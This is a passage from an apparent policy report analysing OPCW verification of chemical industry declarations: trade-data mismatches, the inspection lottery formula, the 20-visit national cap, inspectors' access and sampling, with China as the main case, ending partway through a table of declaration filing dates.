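Even if bookkeeping explains nearly all the discrepancies, a few could be real diversions, which would be easy to overlook among so many false alarms. Matching figures do not rule out diversion either. A government that planned to divert an imported chemical could declare the import in full, knowing that its supplier would report the sale, and then misstate what happened to the chemical at home. With Schedule 3 chemicals it might not have to lie, because companies that only use them do not file site declarations. Precursors that a country makes for itself leave no foreign trade record, which limits what comparing trade figures can reveal about a country with an industry as large as China's.

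To reduce the mismatches, China proposed uniform rules for destination and transit countries, clearer rules for shipments at the turn of the year and a standard procedure for collecting the data. It also wanted National Authorities to discuss discrepancies at their meetings. They did so in November 2024, at a meeting of 200 participants from 128 states that also covered the role of customs offices, according to the OPCW (2025). The 2024 guidance came out after the deadline for declaring 2023 figures, so any improvement would appear only in later declarations.

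### Plants missing from the list

The Secretariat has no routine right to search for undeclared plants. In guidance for British companies, the UK government (2016) explains that inspectors come mainly to verify the accuracy of a site's declaration and confirm that its activities comply with the Convention. Inspectors may find errors at a declared site, but they cannot use a routine inspection to examine a neighboring factory, and undeclared sites are never selected for routine inspection.

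Trade data can sometimes help the Secretariat detect undeclared plants. Suppose a country imports 50 tonnes of thiodiglycol and declares no plant that uses it. The declaration threshold is one tonne, so either the chemical was stored or split among 50 or more small users, or at least one plant is missing from the declaration. This reasoning is weaker for Schedule 3 chemicals, since their users do not have to declare. It fails for OCPFs, which make up most declared sites, because governments do not report trade in unlisted chemicals to the OPCW.

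Company websites, business directories and satellite images might reveal some of these plants, but a researcher could not tell whether a plant was missing from the declarations without the list of declared sites, which the OPCW does not publish. Its reports for 2023 and 2024 count errors at inspected sites but not plants discovered late. The number of declared OCPFs rose from 4,526 at the end of 2023 to 4,617 at the end of 2024. Some of the additions may be old plants that a government had only just found, but the totals do not separate them from new ones.

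Finding missing plants is therefore mainly a job for each government. *Collecting Information at the National Level for Declaration* (Tanzman and Kellman, 2000), a paper for an OPCW seminar in Beijing, describes the legal tools available. A government needs only internal arrangements to get reports from its own plants, but it usually has to place private companies under a legal duty to report. Tanzman and Kellman warned that without penalties, compliance "will likely be insufficient", and that penalties work only if the government pays for enforcement. They added that permits help officials identify the plants that must report, but can be burdensome to administer.

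Some governments adapted existing systems. Sweden, for example, used its controls on hazardous chemical products to collect the data for Schedules 2 and 3. Tanzman and Kellman also recommended that the duty to report cover people who discover an undeclared plant, which would give officials a source of information other than the plant's owner.

British figures suggest that a National Authority can miss many small users and traders. According to the UK government, the number of organisations supplying data for the national totals rose from 193 in 2010 to 289 in 2012. The government gives no reason for the increase, but it is more likely that officials found companies they had missed, or began asking more companies to report, than that the number of British companies handling these chemicals grew by half in two years. Most of these organisations handle too little to be declared sites, so the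 figures do not show that Britain had overlooked large plants.

Chinese officials can check companies' declarations against permit records, but only for plants that need permits, and the Secretariat cannot repeat the check. Training and outreach can get companies that did not know the rules to declare, but they do not help when the government wants to leave a site out. Syria has amended its original declaration 20 times, and the additions include a weapons production facility and four research sites. These amendments followed questions from a special OPCW team, not routine industry inspections.

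## How plants are chosen for inspection, and how rarely

Inspectors can check a declaration only at the sites they visit, and in 2024 they visited 200 of the 5,072 inspectable sites. The Secretariat chooses Schedule 2 sites by risk ranking, and Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs by weighted lottery. Neither method considers who owns a plant, but the chance of a visit depends heavily on the country and is especially low in China.

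### Risk for Schedule 2, a lottery for the rest

Part VII of the treaty's Verification Annex, which the Federation of American Scientists has put online as *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, says the Secretariat must inspect a new Schedule 2 site above the inspection threshold within a year of its first declaration. Inspectors assess how toxic the chemicals and end products are, how much scheduled chemical and raw material the site usually stores, how much it can produce, and how easily it could switch to making toxic chemicals and filling them into containers. This assessment helps determine how often they return. They can visit a site at most twice a year, and the exact timing should be unpredictable. The treaty sets no limit per country. In 2024 inspectors visited 18 percent of Schedule 2 sites, a pace at which they would return to a site every five or six years on average.

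The treaty requires the Secretariat to choose Schedule 3 sites for inspection at random, weighted by geography and by what it knows about each plant and its chemical. Inspectors visited 10 of the 374 inspectable sites in 2024, or just under 3 percent. A plant making phosgene, a Schedule 3 chemical, was no more likely to be inspected than the average "other chemical production facility" (OCPF).

The lottery for OCPFs is more complicated. The Secretariat has used the present version since 2012, and the OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011) gives the formula. Each site's relevance score is the product of five factors taken from its declaration and inspection history. The table shows how the score is calculated for two invented sites.

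| Factor | Possible values | Pesticide works, 5,000 tonnes a year | Urea plant, 500,000 tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of plants making unlisted organic chemicals, to the power of 1.5 | 1 or more | 8 (four plants) | 1 (one plant) |
| Total output | 3 for 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes; 1 for less or more | 3 | 1 |
| Product group | 1, 3 or 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine chemicals | 7 if any plant makes them; otherwise 1 | 7 | 1 |
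| Time since last inspection | 1 if none in the past ten years; otherwise years since the visit, divided by ten | 1 | 1 |
| Score | | 1,176 | 1 |

The formula gives medium-sized sites more weight than very large ones, presumably because a huge plant that runs one process is hard to convert. It also depends heavily on the items that governments most often declare wrongly, such as product codes and plant counts. If the pesticide works declared all four plants but did not report that any of them makes phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine chemicals, its score would fall from 1,176 to 168. Since the formula is public, a government that wanted to keep inspectors away from a site would know which entries to change.

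The Secretariat then sorts each country's unvisited OCPFs into thirds by score and combines the thirds from all countries into pools A, B and C. Sites already inspected go into pool D, which receives a fixed share of visits. That share was 5 percent until 2011 and 20 percent in 2015. For the remaining visits, the Secretariat draws 85 percent of sites from pool A, 10 percent from B and 5 percent from C, so even the urea plant has a small chance of a visit.

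Within a pool, half of a country's weight depends on how many sites it has there. The country gets one point plus half the square root of that number, so a country with 4 sites gets 2 points and one with 400 gets 11. The second country has 100 times as many sites but only 5.5 times as many points, so on this half of the calculation each of its sites is about one-eighteenth as likely to be chosen. The other half applies the same formula to the sum of the sites' relevance scores, which also limits the weight of countries with many sites.

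The scores affect the choice of inspection sites less than the OPCW had hoped. In 2011 it expected 54 percent of OCPF visits to go to sites scoring 100 or more. In the plan for 2022, the share was 40 percent, according to the OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023). These sites were still favoured, since they made up 22 percent of the total. Most of the effect comes from the division into pools, because the score makes little difference within a pool. Low-scoring sites made up 14 percent of pool A but 25 percent of the sites chosen from it, probably because the top third of a small country's list includes some low-scoring sites and the country weights favour small countries.

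The treaty also lists proposals by member states as a weighting factor for OCPFs. The selection method, which is formally still an interim measure, leaves this factor out because members have not agreed on how to use it. A government that suspects a plant in another country therefore cannot use the lottery to send inspectors there.

### The limit of 20 visits

After the draw, the Secretariat has to apply a limit for each country. The combined number of Schedule 3 and OCPF inspections in a calendar year cannot exceed three plus 5 percent of the sites the country has declared in those two categories, or 20, whichever is lower. This rule is in Part IX of the Verification Annex, which the US government publishes on its Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site as *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. Part VIII, in the FAS copy, repeats the rule for Schedule 3.

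| Declared Schedule 3 and OCPF sites | Three plus 5 percent | Yearly limit | Limit as a share of sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 4 | 20% |
| 100 | 8 | 8 | 8% |
| 340 | 20 | 20 | 6% |
| 1,387 (China in 2015) | 72 | 20 | 1.4% |

The percentage rule alone would have allowed 72 such visits in China in 2015. China received exactly 20, according to *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2015)*, with 11 at Schedule 3 sites and 9 at OCPFs. The next year's edition, in the chapter *On-site Inspections by OPCW*, again reported 20 for 2016, with 7 at Schedule 3 sites and 13 at OCPFs. Schedule 2 visits don't count toward the limit, and China received 7 of them in 2015 and 8 in 2016. Of the 28 industry visits in 2016, 18 were in the coastal provinces of Jiangsu, Zhejiang and Shandong.

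Because the two categories share one limit, every visit to a Schedule 3 site in China takes the place of a visit to an OCPF. Over the two years, inspectors visited about 5 percent of China's Schedule 3 sites a year, close to the world rate at the time, but only about 0.9 percent of its OCPFs. The world rate for OCPFs was about 4 percent in 2018, based on figures in the OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2018* (2019). Inspectors visited roughly one in five of China's Schedule 2 sites a year, similar to the rate in the rest of the world. The shortfall is therefore in the OCPFs, the plants that governments have to report the least about.

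When a country reaches its limit, the Secretariat gives the remaining visits to other countries. In the plan for 2022, Asia had 59 percent of inspectable OCPFs but was to receive 51 percent of the inspections. The gap was wider in 2018, when Asia had 58 percent of all inspectable industry sites but received 42 percent of the inspections.

The limit also changes what a government gains or loses by declaring a plant. In a country with 100 sites, every 20 additional ones can bring another visit a year. Above 340 sites, declaring more does not add visits. China could have declared a thousand fewer plants in 2015 and still faced a limit of 20, so a wish for fewer inspections nationally does not explain why its declared total fell after 2008. An individual plant's operator might still have wanted to keep it off the list. A government with a limit of 20 also knows, after the twentieth visit, that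 no more routine inspections of these sites can happen before January.

The treaty text sets the number at 20, so the Secretariat cannot raise it, even with a bigger budget. The drafters of a treaty on AI data centers could choose a different rule.

### The odds for a Chinese plant

China had 1,390 inspectable sites in 2023. About 40 were in Schedules 1 and 2, and the other 1,350 or so were subject to the lottery. The table compares their chances of inspection with those of similar sites elsewhere, using the OPCW's figures for 2024. It assumes that China receives its full 20 visits every year, that the number of sites stays the same, and that every site has the same chance each year, even if it has been inspected before.

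| | Visits a year | Inspectable Schedule 3 and OCPF sites | Chance of a visit in one year | Chance of at least one visit in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 20 | about 1,350 | 1.5% | 14% |
| World | 147 | 4,815 | 3.1% | 27% |
| World outside China | 127 | about 3,465 | 3.7% | 31% |

At 20 visits a year, inspectors would need 67 years to see each of these Chinese sites once. Individual sites differ from the average, and a pesticide works in pool A is much more likely to be inspected than a urea plant in pool C. The ten-year figures would also be somewhat higher if inspectors never returned to a site. Neither point changes the comparison much. To give Chinese sites the world's average chance of inspection, the Secretariat would have to make about 41 visits a year, twice what the treaty allows.

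China is nevertheless the most inspected member. The State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) counted 701 inspections in China by the end of 2024, including 508 at civilian industrial sites. Most of the other 193 appear to concern chemical weapons that Japanese forces abandoned during the Second World War, which OPCW inspectors visit several times a year. These visits do not examine China's chemical industry, so 508 is the relevant number.

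China's 508 inspections are a large number only compared with countries that have far fewer plants. It had received 11 percent of the roughly 4,760 industry inspections the OPCW had carried out worldwide by the end of 2024, but it has more than a quarter of the world's inspectable sites. Even if each visit had been to a different site that is still open, about 880 of China's 1,390 sites would never have been inspected. The true number must be higher, because inspectors return to Schedule 2 sites and some of the plants they visited have closed.

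Inspectors have not finished first visits in other countries either. They had visited 1,895 OCPFs by the end of 2018, when 4,264 were inspectable, so more than half had never been visited. But according to the OPCW, three-quarters of the 79 countries with inspectable sites had few or no unvisited OCPFs left in 2022. Four countries had between 50 and 350 unvisited ones in each of pools A, B and C, and China is presumably at the top of that range.

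For the conflict hypothesis, these odds matter more than the long run of clean reports. If a government misused one declared OCPF, chosen at random, that plant would have roughly a six in seven chance of going a decade without a routine inspection, and inspectors who did come might miss the misuse. Random selection can still deter a government that needs many plants, because the chance that none of them is inspected in a decade falls to about 22 percent with ten plants.

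### How many inspections the world pays for

The number of industry inspections rose slowly until 2014, stayed level for six years and collapsed in the pandemic.

| Year | Industry inspections |
|---|---|
| 2009–2011 | 208 a year |
| 2012 | 219 |
| 2013 | 229 |
| 2014–2019 | 241 a year |
| 2020 | 82 |
| 2021 | 80 |
| 2022 | 160 |
| 2023 | 196 |
| 2024 | 200 |
| 2025 | 200 |
| 2026 | 210 planned |
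| 2027 | 241 planned |

If the OPCW had kept up its earlier pace, it would have carried out 528 more inspections between 2020 and 2025, slightly more than the total China has received since 1997. Britain and India both want the OPCW to return to its earlier number of inspections. The UK government's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties* welcomed the plan to return to 241 in 2027 and asked for continued adequate resources. The British ambassador repeated the demand in March 2026 (Rampling, in *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*).

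The main obstacles are cost and access. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) warned that even the 210 inspections planned for 2026 might not be feasible because of worsening security, rising travel costs and restrictions in several countries. Late payments by members had also forced the organisation to take three million euros from its reserve in 2025. The 2027 figure comes from the two-year budget members approved in 2025. It may have changed, because the Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents* lists another Executive Council decision on the 2027 budget, dated 7 October 2026.

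The OPCW can afford more inspections by combining two in one trip. It made 57 such trips in 2018 and saved more than 432,000 euros in travel costs. China accepted five combined trips in 2015 and five in 2016. Five countries with inspectable sites, including Russia and Vietnam, had not agreed to combined trips by the end of 2018.

Returning to 241 inspections a year would do little for coverage in China. China's Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs already reach their inspection limit in a normal year, so all 41 extra inspections would go to other countries unless the Secretariat used some on Schedule 2 sites in China. The gap in inspection odds between Chinese plants and plants elsewhere would widen.

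### China's proposals and the case against them

In its 2023 position paper, China asked for fewer repeat inspections at plants that handle a family of phosphorus compounds listed in the treaty's schedules as 2B04. Manufacturers use some of these compounds as flame retardants, and demand has grown as customers have moved away from older retardants containing chlorine or bromine. China reported that such plants now make up 60 to 70 percent of declared Schedule 2 facilities and have contributed to a backlog of inspections. It argued that the treaty requires the Secretariat to base the frequency of these inspections on risk, and that widespread civilian use should count as evidence of lower risk.

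The argument has some merit. Every new Schedule 2 site must have an initial inspection, whatever it makes. In 2024, a Schedule 2 inspection took 18 inspector-days on average, compared with 8 for an OCPF. Ten fewer Schedule 2 inspections would free enough staff time for about twenty OCPF inspections, and some of these plants could be easier to convert to weapons production than a flame-retardant plant.

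The compounds can still be dangerous despite the commercial demand for them. The 2B04 family shares a chemical bond with sarin, and in 2018 inspectors detected a 2B04 chemical at a Syrian military research centre in Barzah, which Syria had still not explained six years later. Schedule 2 sites also produce more open questions than other sites do. In 2018 they received 42 of the 241 industry inspections but accounted for 9 of the 13 that ended with an issue requiring further attention. Part of the reason is surely that Schedule 2 declarations contain more figures to check. The OPCW did not report how many of the nine sites handled flame retardants, so the figures are a stronger reason to keep Schedule 2 visits in general than to keep them at plants that handle flame retardants.

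The change would also benefit China in a way its paper did not mention. Schedule 2 inspections are the only industry inspections in China that could easily increase, because no national limit applies to them. If the Secretariat moved inspections from Schedule 2 sites to OCPFs, China could receive fewer Schedule 2 inspections and would receive no additional OCPF inspections while it remained at its national limit.

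China's other proposal concerns OCPFs that had their only inspection long ago. These sites are in pool D, from which the Secretariat selects few sites to inspect. Only 16 of the 162 OCPF inspections planned for 2022 were repeats. As countries run out of unvisited sites, they drop out of the other three pools. China warned in 2023, citing the Secretariat's assessment, that the number of countries with unvisited OCPFs would fall from 50 to 30 within five to eight years, concentrating inspections in fewer countries. It proposed treating a site as unvisited once a certain time had passed since its initial inspection, which would return such sites in all countries to the other three pools.

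An inspection from 2005 is weak evidence about a plant today, and under the Executive Council's guidelines, no country with industry to inspect should go more than about eight years without a visit. But making inspected sites eligible again would reduce the chance of a visit for sites that have never been inspected, because the same number of visits would be spread over thousands more sites. Most of the never-inspected sites are in a handful of countries, and China probably has the most. If enough visits moved elsewhere, China might receive fewer than its limit of 20.

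Members have argued for more than twenty years over whether to distribute inspections by country or by number of plants. In 2004 the United States and Switzerland proposed a method that gave more weight to the number of plants, which would have shifted the burden away from countries with small industries, according to a US diplomatic cable released by WikiLeaks (2004). The present formula is a compromise, and in 2019 the Secretariat adjusted it to make quick repeat visits less likely. The number of countries due for an OCPF inspection then rose to 46 in the 2020 plan but was down to 41 in the 2022 plan.

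Another part of China's proposal, which should be easier to accept, would direct repeat visits to OCPFs where the first inspection left an unresolved finding, or where output or the number of plants has since changed substantially. This would make use of what inspectors have already learned. The present formula uses nothing from earlier inspections except the date of the last one. Members discussed both the Schedule 2 risk method and the OCPF lottery in 2024, but they do not appear to have agreed to any change to the selection rules in 2026.

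## What inspectors may see inside a plant

The Secretariat's inspectors have up to 24 hours at an OCPF, or up to four days at a Schedule 2 site, to compare the plant with its declaration. They have a right to see some things, but can see others only if the host government agrees. The treaty leaves more to the government's agreement at OCPFs, by far the largest category of plant, than at Schedule 2 sites.

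### From the notice to the factory gate

The *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part II*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, contains the general rules for inspections. *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, from the UK National Authority (UKNA), explains to companies how a visit works in practice. How much warning a site gets and how long the visit lasts depend on the site's category. The effort figures are the inspector-days that the OPCW reported for 2024, divided by the number of visits. An inspector-day is one inspector's work for one day.

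| Site | Minimum notice | Maximum length | Average effort in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 24 hours before the team enters the country | No limit | 21 inspector-days |
| Schedule 2 | 48 hours before the team reaches the site | 96 hours | 18 inspector-days |
| Schedule 3 | 120 hours before the team reaches the site | 24 hours | 10 inspector-days |
| OCPF | 120 hours before the team reaches the site | 24 hours | 8 inspector-days |

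The two sides can agree to extend a visit. Inspectors could ask to work through the night, but according to the UKNA they try to keep to the plant's normal hours.

Governments have some control over who inspects their plants. The Secretariat sends each member a list of its inspectors, and the member can reject any of them within 30 days without giving a reason. It can also object to an inspector later, but the objection takes 30 days to take effect, and once a government has received notice of an inspection, it cannot remove anyone from that team. Accepted inspectors get visas valid for at least two years, so they do not need a new one for each visit. If rejections leave the Secretariat with too few inspectors for a country, the Director-General refers the problem to the Executive Council.

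The notice names the site and the inspectors, and the government must acknowledge it within an hour. The team flies to a point of entry that the government has designated in advance, and the government must help it get from there to the plant within 12 hours. Officials at the point of entry check the team's equipment against the OPCW's approved list and may exclude anything that does not match. In Britain, two civil servants and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down then escort the team, which usually has two to four inspectors. Having a military specialist among the hosts is therefore not unique to state-led economies.

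With five days' warning, an operator can wash out a reactor or empty a storeroom, but probably can't dismantle a production line unnoticed or forge three years of consistent invoices. In 2024 members discussed lengthening the notice period, which would help operators prepare for inspections but also give any who were cheating more time to remove evidence.

### Inside the plant

Inspectors arrive knowing little about how the plant works, because declarations do not describe its manufacturing processes in detail. The company therefore begins with a briefing of up to three hours on the site, its products and its safety rules. In India, the NACWC also has plants explain access restrictions and confidentiality rules in the briefing. The team may then tour the site before agreeing on an inspection plan with the company and the escorts.

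During the physical inspection, the team follows the chemicals through the plant, from the raw material stores to the reactors, product tanks and waste treatment. It may also ask to see laboratories, disused plants, workshops and first-aid rooms. The UKNA tells companies to expect questions about special detectors, air filters and the medicines that first-aiders keep. These are useful clues because a plant making a nerve agent would need protection that a dye works does not. Inspectors are not allowed to operate equipment, but they can ask staff to demonstrate it. They can also ask the host's representatives to take photographs, and each side keeps a copy.

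Inspectors may interview any employee, but only in the presence of government representatives, who can object to questions they consider irrelevant. If the team leader insists, the question goes to the government in writing, and the team can record any refusal in its report. An employee who knew about illegal work would have to reveal it in front of an official. At a state-owned plant, that official and the plant's manager may have the same superiors, so interviews are probably least useful in the case the conflict hypothesis describes.

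The team then checks the declaration against the plant's records. It looks at records from the previous three calendar years at a Schedule 2 site, and from the previous year at a Schedule 3 site or OCPF. It calculates a mass balance for scheduled chemicals, which compares the amount that entered the plant or was made there with the amount that was used, sold, wasted or left in stock. Suppose a dye works starts the year with 5 tonnes of thiodiglycol, buys 60 and ends with 8, so it has 57 tonnes to account for. If its production records show 54 tonnes in the dye and its waste records show 1, inspectors will ask what happened to the other 2. Inspectors at an OCPF check only the total output of unlisted organic chemicals, which is a much weaker test because it does not trace any particular raw material.

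The team gives the host its preliminary findings in writing within 24 hours of finishing the inspection. A government representative countersigns them only to show that the government has taken note of them. The inspectors must complete their final report within ten days, and the government can attach comments before the report goes to the Director-General. Inspectors who disagree with their colleagues can attach their own observations. The team leader discusses the findings with supervisors in The Hague and may change the report as a result, so the plant compares the final version with the preliminary one.

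### Rights, agreements and covered screens

The general rules give inspectors "unimpeded access" to the site and the right to see any records they consider relevant. But the special rules for each category take precedence, and several are narrower. The table is based on the treaty text published by the OPCW.

| | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | OCPF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared plants | Inspectors have access | Inspectors have access | Inspectors have access, but the host may limit it |
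| Rest of the site | The host must grant access to clear up an ambiguity, but may limit it | The two sides agree on how much access to give | The two sides agree on how much access to give |
| Records | The host must provide them "as appropriate" | Both sides must agree that they would help | Both sides must agree that they would help |
| Sampling | Required | Optional | Optional |
| Analysis in an outside laboratory | The team decides | The host must consent | The host must consent |
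| Facility agreement | Required unless both sides waive it | Only if the host asks | Only if the host asks |

A facility agreement is a standing arrangement between the OPCW and a government for inspecting one site. It settles which areas inspectors may enter, how they take samples and where the plant keeps confidential documents. The two sides negotiate it after the first inspection of a Schedule 2 site, starting from a model text. The agreement avoids arguments during later visits, but it also gives the host a fairly good idea of what inspectors will want to see.

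Where the host may limit access, the rules for managed access let it protect secrets while still showing that the plant complies. According to the UKNA, a company can cover a sensitive machine, log off computers that have nothing to do with the inspection, remove unrelated papers from an office or let only one or two inspectors into a room. It can also offer random selective access, in which the inspectors choose one building or filing cabinet to see from many, if necessary with confidential passages blacked out. Because the company does not know which one they will choose, it would have to clean up all of them to hide something.

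The UKNA advises companies to use these techniques sparingly, since routine use makes inspectors suspicious and leads to more questions. If a host withholds too much, inspectors may also record an "uncertainty", their most serious finding. They can do so if missing records prevent them from completing a mass balance, or if they cannot see enough of the site to rule out Schedule 1 chemicals. According to the UKNA, other members would take an uncertainty as a sign that the country was not complying. In Britain, the company could also be prosecuted.

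This threat gives inspectors leverage even where the treaty requires them to negotiate. Inspectors recorded no uncertainties in 2023 or 2024, which suggests that hosts nearly always show enough to avoid one. But the published results would look the same if inspectors accepted less than they would like because they did not want to start a dispute with a member government.

Governments also differ in tone when they describe inspections to companies. Singapore Customs assures companies that routine inspections "are cooperative in nature and are not investigative". The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which escorts inspectors at American plants, warns in *Lessons learned from industry inspections* that verification covers the entire declared site. Both descriptions are accurate, because inspectors can ask about any part of the site but depend on the host's help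 to get answers.

### Secrecy after the visit

Companies accept inspections more readily if their secrets stay in the building. The treaty's Confidentiality Annex therefore allows inspectors to request only the information they need, and forbids them to record things they happen to see that are unrelated to compliance. Plans and photographs can stay locked up at the plant. The inspection report may contain only facts relevant to compliance, and only OPCW staff who need to know may read confidential material. At the end of a British visit, officials check that the inspectors have erased their hard drives and are not taking any documents without the plant's consent.

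Inspectors sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave the job, and the treaty's own ban on revealing confidential information has no end date. The Director-General can discipline staff who break these rules and, in serious cases, lift their immunity from prosecution. But the OPCW accepts no liability for leaks by its staff, even if they reveal a company's valuable process.

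These protections make independent accounts of inspectors' access in any country, including China, hard for outsiders to obtain. Inspectors may not discuss what they learned about a country with anyone outside the Secretariat, so they cannot publicly correct a government that exaggerates how well its inspections went. Even other member governments routinely receive only general reports on the results.

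### What a sample can prove

Chemical analysis depends less on the host's paperwork than any other part of an inspection. At the inspectors' request, plant staff take a sample while the team watches, and the host may keep part of it. The team tries to analyse the sample on site with its own instruments. On-site analysis usually requires two more inspectors and a laboratory of about 20 square metres, so the government learns beforehand that sampling is planned. If a sample goes to outside laboratories, at least two must test it.

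A positive result can reveal something that a plant has kept out of its records. If a plant declares only pesticide ingredients but has traces of a sarin precursor in its waste pipe, its invoices will not explain them. The result may still not show who made the chemical, when or why. The chemical found at Barzah in Syria remained unexplained for years, even though the OPCW had a special mandate there, with access to every room, that routine factory inspectors do not have.

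A negative result shows only that the team found no undeclared scheduled chemical in the places it sampled that day. It cannot show how much of a declared chemical the plant made last year. The routine rules also do not direct inspectors to look for unscheduled toxic chemicals, so a new nerve agent could be illegal and still not be among the substances the test is meant to find.

Inspectors took samples in only 55 of 1,923 industry inspections from 2015 to 2024, or about 3 percent. The yearly number of inspections with sampling fell from 11 in 2015 to 6 in 2019, so the decline began before the pandemic. It was back at 6 in 2024. The treaty requires sampling at Schedule 2 sites, but at least 36 of the 42 Schedule 2 inspections in 2024 went without it.

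Cost is one reason. China's 2023 position paper cited the expense of transporting equipment and reagents and asked the Secretariat to concentrate on-site analysis on higher-risk Schedule 2 sites. This would make sense if the number of sampling visits stayed the same. But OCPF inspectors already have no mass balance for individual raw materials, and under China's proposal they would rarely have samples either.

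### What a clean result establishes

A clean result means that the declared site matched its declaration on the day of the visit, as far as inspectors could see, and that its records supported the declared figures for the period checked. Equipment and stocks show the plant's current state. Records go back one to three years, but their accuracy depends on the honesty of the people who kept them.

Suppose a pesticide plant declared as an OCPF uses one of its reactors to make a weapons agent for two weeks in March. By the time inspectors arrive in October, the staff have cleaned the reactor and removed the product. The plant declares its yearly output only as a range, so losing two weeks of pesticide production would probably not change the declared range. To detect this without a sample, the inspectors would have to notice unusual filters, a suspicious gap in the production log or a nervous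 employee. A permanent weapons line would be much harder to hide, because its equipment and safety systems would still be there.

At a Schedule 2 site the same deception would take more work. Diverted thiodiglycol would leave a gap in the mass balance, and the plant would need false sales or waste records to hide it. In a market economy, the supposed buyer might be an independent company whose records do not match the plant's. Where the state owns both companies, it could order them to keep matching false records, and inspectors have no routine right to visit the buyer. Inspectors are therefore less likely to detect diversion when the government orders it than when a manager hides it from the government.

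### Access in China

In China, central and local government share the work of receiving inspectors. The joint meeting of government bodies coordinates the visits from Beijing. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, provinces have their own implementation bodies, as do cities and counties in regions with a large chemical industry. These local bodies supervise the plants and help them meet their obligations, so the officials who help a factory prepare for inspectors may also have checked its declaration.

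China began preparing for inspections early. In 1997 and 1998 it held two workshops with the OPCW at a pesticide factory in Qingdao, where about 70 international inspectors, including some of the first, practised on-site verification. In 2003 China told the other members that it had spent large sums on training officials and company executives, including in how to receive inspections.

By March 2003 China had received 62 inspections, including 16 at sites with chemical weapons abandoned by Japan. It reported that all the results were consistent with its declarations. Twenty years later it had received 475 inspections of industry alone. The government again reported that all inspections had confirmed its compliance, and said that the teams had spoken highly of its cooperation.

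These claims are plausible even if some declarations contained mistakes. In 2023 and 2024, inspectors worldwide asked for additions or clarifications after more than half of their inspections, and about 5 percent of inspections ended with an issue requiring further attention. If the same rates applied to the 75 industry inspections China received from 2018 to 2022, about 40 would have led to such a request and about four to an issue. China could still fairly say that all 75 confirmed its compliance, because errors of this kind are not violations.

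China's complaint about "arbitrary discretion" in evaluating results suggests that it has disagreed with some findings, at its own plants or elsewhere. In the same passage, China asked for simpler procedures and less disruption to production, but did not name a case or accuse inspectors of demanding improper access.

China has supported sampling in principle. In its *Position Paper* (2008), the government expected on-site analysis to make Schedule 2 verification "increasingly thorough", but argued that inspections should be less intense where the risk is lower. China's 2023 report does not give the number of inspections that included sampling. At the worldwide rate of about 3 percent, two or three of its 75 inspections would have. None did in 2021 or 2022, when the OPCW took no samples at any industrial site in the world.

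### The pandemic years

The treaty obliges governments to let inspectors enter without delay. In early 2022, however, a temporary arrangement that the government negotiated with the Secretariat set the terms on which inspectors could work in China. That year China received 14 Schedule 2 inspections and one Schedule 1 inspection, but none at Schedule 3 sites or OCPFs.

The OPCW's yearly totals do not show how other large states such as India or the United States fared, so the best comparison is with the rest of the world combined. The table treats 2016, when China had 28 industry visits, as a normal year. China's figure for 2020 and 2021 is an estimate, calculated by subtracting the 15 inspections in 2022 and 28 each for 2018 and 2019 from the 75 that China reported for 2018 to 2022.

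| | Normal year | 2020 and 2021 together | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 28 | about 4 (7% of normal) | 15 (54%) |
| Rest of the world | 213 | about 158 (37%) | 145 (68%) |

Inspections fell everywhere, but they appear to have nearly stopped in China for two years. That would hold even if the estimate were off by a few visits. The figures do not separate the effect of China's border rules from that of the Secretariat's decisions about where it could safely send staff.

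The results for 2022 look better when measured in inspector-days. China received 14 Schedule 2 inspections, about twice its usual number, and such inspections take more than twice as long as OCPF visits. At the average rates for 2024, they would have required about four-fifths of the inspector-days of a normal year in China. With limited access, the Secretariat sensibly concentrated on the sites that the treaty treats as riskier. But about 1,350 Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs, 97 percent of China's inspectable total, received no visits that year.

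China presented its handling of the pandemic as a sign of cooperation. It opened five temporary points of entry, let teams enter during official holidays, accepted inspections in two consecutive weeks and allowed teams to travel between distant provinces to visit several Schedule 2 sites on one trip. These concessions probably made the 14 inspections possible. Many such practical decisions belong to the host, so a less willing government could have kept to its usual points of entry, admitted no teams during holidays and received fewer visits without formally refusing any. Inspections recovered quickly once China reopened, with nine in roughly the first four months of 2023, a pace of about 27 a year.

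Declarations continued throughout, because governments can file them without travel. China received one online inspection in October 2022, but it concerned chemical weapons abandoned by Japan, and the government reported none at industrial plants. A video inspection would also be weaker evidence than a visit, since the host can choose where to point the camera. Instruments installed at the plant could keep recording while inspectors were shut out, but the treaty prescribes them only for Schedule 1 facilities.

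## Comparing state-led and market economies

China has the largest chemical industry of any member and kept its borders closed longer than most countries during the pandemic, so its record alone cannot show whether state ownership makes declarations or inspections worse. Comparisons with other countries can help separate the effect of state ownership from the effects of industry size and border closures. The OPCW publishes the date each government filed its declarations, but not inspection results by country.

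### Who files on time

The table covers nine states where the government owns or directs much of heavy industry, India as a mixed case, and six states where most industry is private. The filing dates come from the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2023 and 2024* (2025) and its April 2026 note. The 2026 note lists the governments that met the deadline for 2025 but does not give their dates. Where a government filed in parts, the table gives the date for its industrial sites.

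| State | Industry | For 2023 (due 30 March 2024) | For 2024 (due 31 March 2025) | For 2025 (due 31 March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belarus | State-led | 1 March | 26 February | On time |
| China | State-led | 28 March | 21 March | On time |
| Cuba | State-led | 27 March | 29 March | On time |
| Iran | State-led | 15 March | 5 March | Not by the deadline |
| Kuwait | State-led | Late (13 June) | Late (30 March 2026) | On time |
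| Russia | State-led | 19 March | 11 March | On time |
| Saudi Arabia | State-led | 20 March | 20 February | On time |
| Venezuela | State-led | 29 March | 10 February | On time |
| Vietnam | State-led | Late (16 April) | Late (29 April) | Not by the deadline |
| India | Mixed | 26 February | 28 March | On time |
| Denmark | Mostly private | Late (15 April) | Late (16 April) | Not by the deadline |
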